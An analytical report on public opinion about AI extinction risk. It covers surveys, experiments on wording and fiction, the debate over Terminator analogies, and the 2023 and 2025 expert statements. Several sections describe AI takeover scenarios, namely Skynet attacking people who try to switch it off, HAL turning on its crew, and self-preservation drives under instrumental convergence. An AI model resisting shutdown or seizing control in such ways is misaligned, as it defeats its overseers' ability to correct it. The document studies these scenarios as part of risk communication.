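People who compared AI to a thief trusted it much less, even after Cheng and colleagues controlled for age, sex, race, use of AI tools and the warmth of the answer. Those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more, though the effect of "thief" was nearly four times as large. All these factors together explain only a modest part of the variation in trust. Demographics and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent, the 20 comparisons for another 3, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence for 6 more.

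Most people who compared AI to a god seem to have found the idea reassuring, or at least impressive, whereas specialists see an all-knowing machine as the start of the problem. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to alarm people by describing how powerful AI will be.

### Naming AI among the causes of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a safety organisation, uses an open-ended question to ask Americans which three events are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they list only "technology". The share who were aware rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest survey.

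In a survey of 300 people, 24 per cent is 72 people. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent could easily be chance, but the rise from 7 to 24 per cent is too large to be easily explained that way. The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough because some people do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. It puts more weight on the trend than on the 24 per cent figure.

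Readers objected that someone might know the argument about AI and still think three other disasters more likely. The organisation's author replied that few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction. YouGov's 2023 results make that reply doubtful, because four other causes worried more people than AI did, and someone who listed any three of them would have no room for AI. The surveys therefore probably undercount the people who have heard of the risk.

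The trend is striking because YouGov, asking the same question each time, found no more concern in 2026 than in 2023. People who agree that AI could end humanity when a pollster mentions it seem to have become more likely to think of it themselves. The news of those years may have made an existing worry easier to recall, or a minority may have become convinced while others lost interest. We can't tell which, because neither series follows the same people over time.

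### Interviews about computers and takeovers

Some of the worry is older than ChatGPT. In October 2020 the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how people think about social issues, held 25 interviews of about two hours each. Its researchers asked mainly what AI meant to people and how the police, hospitals and child-welfare agencies might use it (*Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, 2021). In a brief of the same name, O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues (2021) concluded that people tended either to see AI as virtuous or to assume that technology was competing with humans and working towards a takeover.

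A sample of twenty-five people is too small to show what share of Americans thought this way. But FrameWorks normally reports a way of thinking only if it appears in the large majority of its interviews, and these interviews took place more than two years before the pause letter. This supports the view in the 2023 LessWrong discussion that ordinary people had the idea before experts began warning them publicly.

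This idea differed from the specialists', though. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on later interviews, focus groups and survey experiments, which included 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, according to the *Methods Supplement* (2026). Some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When researchers told them that AI is not conscious, most of this fear seemed to go away, and they began to talk about AI as a technology people can control.

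FrameWorks welcomes this because it wants the public to think about biased data and unfair treatment of minorities, and it regards fear of a takeover as a misconception. But the specialists' argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. A chess program can beat a person without feeling anything, and a lack of feelings wouldn't make a system with the wrong goal any easier to stop. The participants had apparently assumed that a machine must have feelings before it can have aims. If campaigners don't correct that assumption, their audience may stop worrying as soon as someone points out that machines don't feel.

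*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the reassurance. The researchers asked Americans to read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In one version Corion was autonomous: it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind. In another it was sentient, and the breeze gave it intense pleasure. People told that Corion had feelings rated its independence about 37 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people told that it had none. So when FrameWorks told people that AI isn't conscious, many probably took this to mean that it can't act for itself either.

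Across four experiments with 2,702 people, autonomy made AI in general seem more threatening than sentience did. The effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and it did not make people more willing to ban advanced AI.

FrameWorks also found that people tend to blame harm on whoever misuses AI, and overlook the companies that make it and the market they sell in. Quinnipiac's respondents, who feared misuse by humans more than autonomous AI, may have been thinking this way. People's answers also depend on what they take "AI" to mean, according to the newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, which repeated a poll with 500 American adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of.

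### Does human-like wording cause the worry?

Critics of AI companies and journalists often complain that words like "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public about what software is. If they are right, such words might cause some of the fear of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

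Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the models underlying chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these readers got articles that described AI in human-like terms, and half got plain wording. The first group read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after the reading, everyone answered questions on 13 topics, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

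The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are if the wording has an effect with how likely they are if it doesn't. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 matters, including loss of control. The remaining result, about whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

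Both versions of the text on chatbots included the unsettling fact that nobody fully understands these models, so the experiment can't show how learning it affects people. One reading session also doesn't show what years of headlines about machines that "want" things might do.

Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is weaker because the questions about it were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, even though the articles were about the gravest dangers. People also described a chatbot in more human-like terms after reading. Talk of danger may therefore lead people to describe AI as human-like, even if such descriptions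 do little to make them afraid.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Experts also differ over what kind of thing AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found their beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving one, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

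Thirty-seven per cent of the experts agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Answers tended to group into these two views, but many people fell between them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identified a similar range, from passive tool to humanlike "digital mind", in interviews with AI professionals and in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts.

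Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He infers that explaining such ideas would help. But some experts could also know little about the research because they weren't worried to begin with, since few people study a danger they don't believe in. Only a tenth of the experts he wrote to replied, and about ten of those who did were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

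The public's comparisons split along roughly the same line. About a third of the answers that Cheng and colleagues collected compare AI to tools, search engines, computers or libraries, which do nothing until someone uses them. Another third compare it to beings of some kind, from assistants and robots to friends, dogs and gods. In Field's survey, the experts who expected AI to act for itself were the worried ones, but among the public's comparisons, the more human-like categories tended to be warmer. The beings people named were mostly helpful or obedient. An assistant acts and can make mistakes, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask anyone whether it might refuse an order.

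## The Terminator comparison

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told a reporter covering the September 2026 AP-NORC poll that his greatest worry about AI was losing his job. He could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. The Los Angeles Times also quoted him as saying, "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody." He added that people relate to it. He didn't know where AI would end up and felt he could do nothing to control it.

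In *The Terminator*, released in 1984, a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Some people survive and fight back, so Skynet sends a killer android, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born. In the sequel, *Terminator 2*, mother and son try to stop anyone from creating Skynet. Most of the screen time goes to androids and fights, and Skynet is rarely seen.

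People who warn about AI have disagreed for years about how to respond when someone mentions *The Terminator*. Many say the real danger is nothing like the film, while others think they should accept the comparison.

### Why many specialists reject it

When Yudkowsky tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response is a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he explains why he won't start the discussion from fiction. A novelist has to choose one course of events and fill in the details, even where an honest forecaster would say "I don't know". The story also has to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that a film in which humanity suddenly died out without warning wouldn't be much fun,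 though such an extinction may be far more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors.

He makes the point about detail with some arithmetic. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of an idea. Suppose a scenario, such as AI putting people into capsules as in *The Matrix*, is so specific that the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would cut them to 2², or 4 to 1 against, and the scenario would then be worth discussing. Another eight bits would make the odds 64 to 1 in favour. Almost all the work therefore goes into finding an idea that deserves attention, and someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that work. (Yudkowsky chose the numbers 100 and 98 to illustrate the point. They don't measure anything.)

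He finds that people treat the *Terminator* films as a precedent, as if the war in them had happened on another planet, and ask whether it will happen here too. He doesn't think viewers believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet becomes self-aware in *Terminator 2*. He once caught himself doing the same thing when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

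Another objection is that the film seems to teach people to expect malice from machines. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was "for real". She said AI risk didn't look much like the film, and mocked the idea that "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large threats, recalled that in the early days every article about its work on AI had a Terminator in it. She told Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real systems have no malevolence.

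Piper also thought that such films had damaged work on AI risk by making the subject seem ridiculous to anyone who pictured them, a reaction specialists had long feared.

### The case for saying yes

Piper's answer prompted a reply in 2022 from skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who would have told Yglesias that the threat was real, "not the time travel stuff obviously, but the AI part 100%". The argument for this answer has roughly three steps:

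1. AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which is the specialists' own central argument.
2. The same two possibilities are what make stories about rogue AI believable, which is why there are so many of them.
3. So someone who asks about *The Terminator* already has a sound outline of the argument, and a communicator who says "no, it's not like that" takes it away and makes the person feel stupid.

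This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection about detail. "A powerful machine might not share our goals" is a far less specific claim than "machines will keep us in capsules", so it needs far less evidence to be worth discussing. But the second step proves less than it may seem to, because audiences can find a story gripping and easy to follow even when it is very unlikely, as they do with ghost stories.

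The third step depends on what the listener remembers. Yglesias, who took up skluug's argument in his Slow Boring newsletter post *The case for Terminator analogies*, has seen both films dozens of times. He concedes that someone who saw them once twenty years ago probably remembers a strong man in a leather jacket firing a shotgun. That person, he says, will understandably think a communicator who likens AI risk to *The Terminator* is an idiot.

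Skluug also suspected that many people reject the comparison simply because the film sounds silly and they don't want to sound silly too. But the film sounds silly largely because a machine in it tries to wipe out humanity, skluug argued, which is what the specialists fear. A listener who hears "it's not like *The Terminator*", followed by a description of AI killing everyone, will wonder whether the speaker is hiding something. Skluug called this way of rejecting the comparison "fundamentally dishonest", but later accepted that the charge was too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of taste.

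Films may also help to win political support. Skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how the United States came to take asteroids seriously. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, then the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention, and politicians of both parties supported work on the threat. Ord doubted that other causes could repeat this success. It is also unclear how much the films contributed, because a real collision had just been in the news.

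Yglesias adds that *The Terminator* annoys AI researchers who think the danger is imaginary, and he takes this as a sign that worried researchers should embrace it. That doesn't follow, since a bad comparison can annoy both sides. His more useful suggestion is about small talk. When asked whether the problem is "like the Terminator", his imaginary safety researcher answers "Basically!" and immediately explains that the worry is the part where a computer meant to defend the country decides that humanity is the threat, not the androids with shotguns. Piper would presumably have corrected the same mistake about androids, so much of their disagreement is over whether to begin by accepting or rejecting the comparison.

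### How close the film comes to the specialists' concern

The critics have misremembered Skynet's motive. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. As skluug points out, nobody in either account says that Skynet hates people. It attacks them because they are an obstacle, much as instrumental convergence would predict. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down. Skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine calls humanity a plague.

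The first two Terminator films give different reasons for Skynet's attack on humanity, and specialists worry about both. Yglesias reads the first film as a story about a bad instruction, in which someone told Skynet to eliminate threats and it counted everyone as a threat. In the sequel, Skynet's operators really do threaten it.

The androids are the most misleading part of the Terminator films, because a viewer could conclude that AI is dangerous only once it has a body. Skynet does its worst damage without a body, through the missiles it controls, but few viewers talk about those after the film.

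*Terminator 2* may also encourage the belief that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, because Skynet "becomes self-aware" just before it fights back. Nobody has shown that the people in the FrameWorks Institute's research got this idea from a film, but a communicator who accepts the Skynet comparison should probably add that AI can be dangerous without being self-aware.

The war in *Terminator* is too evenly matched. The machines never do anything especially clever, and people with guns hold out for years. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to win almost at once, so there would be no resistance. Skluug says the film differs because there would be no story if humans stood no chance, and concludes that critics who raise this point should say "worse than *Terminator*" instead of "not like *Terminator*".

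Specialists disagree about whether to expect a single Skynet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have described one system that quickly becomes able to overpower everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a society that comes to rely on many AI systems, some of which seek influence and eventually fail together. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about Christiano's scenarios under a headline describing them as "creepier" than *The Terminator*, and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had also meant things like control of the military, and that this scenario was more like the film.

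Yglesias thinks the series is also right about politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research behind Skynet, but in the third film we learn that they only delayed it, because rival armies won't stop building such systems. He concludes that a ban would merely hand the lead to China and that somebody must work out how to build safe AI. But Skynet survives partly because the filmmakers needed it for a third film. Treating its survival as evidence about arms control is the kind of reasoning from fiction that Yudkowsky warned about, and Yudkowsky himself wanted a worldwide halt.

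### Different listeners, and the trouble with analogies

Readers of skluug's essay replied that whether to use the comparison depends on the audience. An engineer or a government adviser may decide within a minute whether to keep listening, and may suspect that anyone who mentions *The Terminator* got the worry from the movies. People with no professional stake may be more forgiving. One reader who often explained AI risk found that most people easily set the time travel aside, and that the film made the danger feel real rather than like a puzzle.

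How much this matters depends on whose help the problem requires. If a few hundred researchers can make AI safe, communicators should avoid putting them off. If making AI safe would take public spending on the scale of the Moon landings, or a law that companies dislike, voters have to understand the danger too, and they will need a short explanation of it.

Other critics distrust all analogies for AI, because people mistake them for arguments. Some specialists compare AI to a baby chimpanzee that is charming until it grows up and attacks its owner, but somebody else could compare it to a golden retriever puppy that grows up to be gentle. Neither comparison contains any information about AI. The chimpanzee example shows that a creature raised with kindness can turn dangerous, which is useful to someone who thinks that impossible, but it doesn't show that AI probably will.

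*The Terminator* has the same weakness. A person who fears AI only because of Skynet, the film's hostile AI, has no answer to a friend who points to Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*. Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can examine a machine that doesn't exist yet, so any forecast has to start from something familiar. That is a fair reason to use the film, but only to introduce the argument. The communicator still has to explain why a capable system might acquire the wrong goals, which the film barely does.

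### Whether fiction causes the worry

Both sides in this dispute assume that films affect what the public thinks about AI. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, provides some of the best evidence on this. It reports the British survey, done before ChatGPT, in which most people felt they had no influence over AI's development. The survey covered 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the country. Before defining AI, the survey asked those who had heard of it how they would describe it to a friend.

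Of the 622 people who answered, 156 (25 per cent) mentioned robots, and nearly 8 per cent (about 48) expressed anxiety without any prompting. Some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Fourteen people mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. So even if all 14 were also anxious, most of the anxious people did not mention fiction.

This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's experience that people mentioned films more than half the time. But he was starting a conversation about very advanced AI, while the British survey asked what AI is. People may bring up *The Terminator* mainly when someone else has raised the subject of danger, or when they want an example everyone knows. Theusch, who put jobs first, described the film as something people relate to.

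Cave and colleagues then showed everyone eight short statements about what AI might do, four based on common hopes and four on common fears. People said whether they had heard each idea before and rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned.

| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% |
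| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% |
| Help us live forever | 19% | 21% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% |

People could worry about a scenario without remembering having heard of it. Only 20 per cent of respondents remembered hearing that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but 51 per cent were concerned about it. So at least 31 per cent were concerned about an idea they didn't recall meeting in the media or in conversation, though they could have forgotten a film that gave them the idea.

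Differences between groups are also evidence against the idea that fiction simply makes people worry about AI. Among women, 39 per cent had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 48 per cent of men. The figures were 39 per cent for people with lower incomes and less education and 47 per cent for better-off people. Yet in later surveys women and people on lower incomes were generally more worried about AI. If stories of a machine uprising were the main source of worry, we would expect these groups to be less worried. This is only suggestive, because the later surveys asked about AI in general, often in other countries.

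The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of fiction more directly in an experiment they described on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which of several popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered the question about films first, so that killer robots would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether the words "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

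Neither the wording nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the question about films. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned fiction. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the phrase "killer robots" didn't increase opposition, and concluded that campaigners were drawing on an existing concern.

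The experiment had about 500 people in each half of its sample, so it could easily have missed an effect of four or five points. It also can't show that science fiction made the fans hostile, because they chose for themselves what to watch. And it was about weapons that kill on an army's orders, which are a different worry from an AI that disobeys everyone.

A later survey, which University of Delaware researchers commissioned in March 2020, covered 1,900 American adults. According to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch any. The most likely explanation is that people who enjoy technology also enjoy films about it, including films that show it as deadly.

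In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used the same survey and followed its respondents over time to study changes of opinion. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI. Science fiction viewing predicted a change only in combination with other factors, such as how people followed the news or talked about technology. They also describe an earlier experiment that paired pictures with text. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, beside text about technology running out of control, and highest among those who saw friendly robots beside text about social progress. So a newspaper's picture of a Terminator may affect opinion when it accompanies an alarming article, even if the film alone changes little.

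Fiction can change political opinions. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce trust in politics, as many had assumed they would. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research, Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI, but that its effect on lay opinion is complex and depends heavily on context. He also discusses the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger's complaint that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, attributing the public's fears to films so that they don't have to answer them.

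A simpler explanation for the talk of films is that people have little else to compare AI with. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that new technology has very rarely threatened to end the world, so experts and ordinary people both borrow from fiction. He quotes the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had heard "the old dude that created AI" (Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer) say that it wasn't safe, and wondered whether we were living in a movie. Snoop Dogg got the warning from an expert and used film to talk about it.

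The evidence as a whole suggests that fiction more often helps people describe a worry than causes it. But every study compares people with more or less exposure to the same culture. Almost every adult in Britain or America knows roughly what a Terminator is, so no study has a comparison group unfamiliar with the idea. The studies also didn't test what communicators should say about the film. An experiment could randomly assign people to hear "yes, it's like *The Terminator*", "no, it isn't", or no mention of the film, each followed by the same explanation of AI risk. It would be cheap to run and could include engineers, officials and the general public.

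### Countries with other stories about machines

If films cause the worry, people who grew up with stories about friendlier machines should worry less. Japan is the usual example, and its best-known fictional robot is probably Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people. Cave and colleagues say that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about the idea of AI as a perfect friend than people in Britain, where 30 per cent were concerned by it and only 11 per cent were excited. But their source, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, is mainly about the English-speaking West, so it is weak evidence for a claim about East Asia.

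The claim also concerns friendship, and someone can welcome a robot companion while fearing an AI system that controls missiles. Japan differs from Britain in other ways, such as the age of its population and its shortage of workers, and either could make machines more welcome regardless of what children read. A better test would ask people in both countries YouGov's extinction question in the same month, and also ask which stories about robots they grew up with.

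Not all Western stories about machines portray them as hostile, and many are much older than Hollywood. Pintér traces these stories back to Greek myths such as that of Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete. He compares Talos to the reprogrammed android that protects a child in *Terminator 2*.

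## Two public statements, in 2023 and 2025

Piper believed that films had made the danger of AI seem ridiculous. Showing that respected people take a danger seriously is one way to counter ridicule, and safety organisations have twice tried to do this with a very short statement and a long list of signatures. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a sentence about extinction, signed mainly by scientists and company leaders. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its signatories included Prince Harry, an adviser to the pope, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump.

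### Twenty-two words about extinction

Signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed this risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They took no position on what governments or companies should do. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that this was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about remedies, and thought a list of 30 possible measures would dilute the message.

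A few prominent experts saw the sentence first, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. It then spread among employees of the large AI companies, and more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people at those companies had signed the pause letter of March 2023. The most likely reason for the difference is that the letter included a request for them to stop work, while the sentence contained no request.

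In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher may keep her worry private because she thinks her colleagues would laugh, until she sees their names on a list and knows that they wouldn't. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

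The list of signatories mostly helps people inside the field, who may worry about what machine-learning professors think of them. The general public doesn't have that worry, so people outside the field learn from the list only that experts are worried.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks gave two reasons for comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The public had paid no attention to pandemics before Covid-19, and countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war. So the comparison was about how the world should handle these risks. But the release's headline put extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote that the signatories wanted it considered "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Many people therefore saw a stronger claim than the one the experts had signed.

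Some critics suspected the company leaders of advertising. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the warning hype in its headline, and cited critics who wanted attention on exploited workers, stolen data and energy use instead. The AI researcher David Krueger later rejected the suspicion in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said the concerns are decades old, far older than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. That history shows the argument didn't begin as marketing, though it doesn't establish why any particular executive signed.

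### How Americans responded in 2023

On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults online, then adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. The poll didn't compare people who knew who had signed with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the signatures persuaded anyone.

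Agreement did not mean that people were anxious. In the same poll, 68 per cent said that in daily life they worried at most "a little bit" about the effects of AI, hardly changed from 71 per cent in April, although the statement had been in the news for three days.

Rethink Priorities also asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. Half of the population would answer 15 per cent or less, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. An earlier survey offered words instead of numbers, and 66 per cent called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinion was stable and both questions covered the same period, at least 16 per cent of Americans would call extinction "not at all likely" and also put its chance at 15 per cent or more. People's numbers on this subject evidently shouldn't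 be taken too literally.

### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities surveyed another 1,101 Americans to find out why people rejected the sentence, and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) covers the 342 who disagreed. Two researchers sorted the explanations, and one person could give several reasons.

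| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

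The survey was not weighted to represent the country, so the percentages are rough. The survey also took place when ChatGPT was new. One person thought danger must be far off because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message.

Many people objected specifically to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others named climate change, which isn't in the sentence, and one expected it to wipe us out long before AI could. Someone who thinks this way might still want strict rules for AI. The sentence combines three claims: that AI could cause extinction, that preventing this should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who rejects one of them has reason to disagree with the whole sentence, so not all of the 26 per cent who disagreed in the first poll think AI is safe.

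Among those who disagreed, 43 per cent of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of the older half. In the larger poll, people aged 18 to 24 were also the most likely to disagree with the sentence, though most of them agreed with it. Yet two months earlier, YouGov had found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. These results are consistent if many young people accept that AI is dangerous but think climate change is worse. But Rethink Priorities found the age difference while exploring the data, and recommends checking it in a larger sample.

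Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparison may stop people from thinking the warning is only about something like job loss. But the word "extinction" already largely prevents that misreading, and the comparison encourages people to rank AI against a danger they find more vivid. A campaigner could keep the benefit by comparing how to deal with the risks rather than how bad they are, as Hendrycks did when he remarked that nobody was thinking about pandemics before Covid-19. His remark also answers the 22 per cent who said that AI was not a threat yet, many of whom seemed to think that this settled the matter. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". But Hendrycks's remark was in the press release, and survey respondents were asked only about the sentence itself.

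The objections specialists are most used to answering were uncommon. About 30 people trusted humans to keep AI under control. Some argued that a machine can only do what people program it to do, and one asked why nobody could just switch off a dangerous AI. About 17 thought AI incapable of causing harm, often because it has no emotions and so no reason to take over. The FrameWorks Institute found the same assumption in its interviews. Only about ten people blamed science fiction for fears about AI.

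A communicator who prepares mainly for the question about the off switch is therefore preparing for a small part of the audience. But these are only the reasons people gave, and they may have thought of them after disagreeing. Most of those who simply said AI wouldn't cause extinction didn't explain why, and some of them may have been relying on the off switch too.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

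The Future of Life Institute had also organised the pause letter. O'Brien reports that no major AI company heeded that letter and that Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time (*Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A short introduction says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists worries about superintelligence, from economic obsolescence to the loss of freedom and dignity, with extinction last.

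The 2023 statement named a danger without proposing a remedy. Signatories of the 2025 statement agreed on a prohibition, though they could each have had a different danger in mind. The prohibition was also open to interpretation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both statements, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text also doesn't explain who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or the public had bought in.

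Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a copy of the launch release with a later date, lists the best-known names. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed again. From outside the field came:

- **Conservative media:** Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck
- **Former officials:** Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Admiral Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the American armed forces; and the former Irish president Mary Robinson
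- **Entertainers and royals:** the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex
- **Religious figures:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI

In its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

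O'Brien reports that the organisers recruited Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters, at a time when the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told him that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now gone mainstream. Tegmark thinks companies can't stop on their own, because each fears that a rival will overtake it. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. He also wrote to the heads of the major American AI companies, but didn't expect them to sign. A campaign to stigmatise their work could succeed without their signatures, whereas the 2023 statement was persuasive because people building AI admitted that it might be dangerous.

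Bannon's signature may help this plan more than an actor's. Readers could attribute a film star's support to fashion, but Bannon took a position that the administration he supports did not welcome. However, his name could put off the many people who dislike him.

Famous people also change the message when they explain it. Gordon-Levitt, whose wife once sat on OpenAI's board, complained that AI companies want to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. ("Slop" is cheap AI-generated material.) He was describing present harms, so a fan could agree with all of it without learning why a superintelligence might escape human control.

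### The poll published with it

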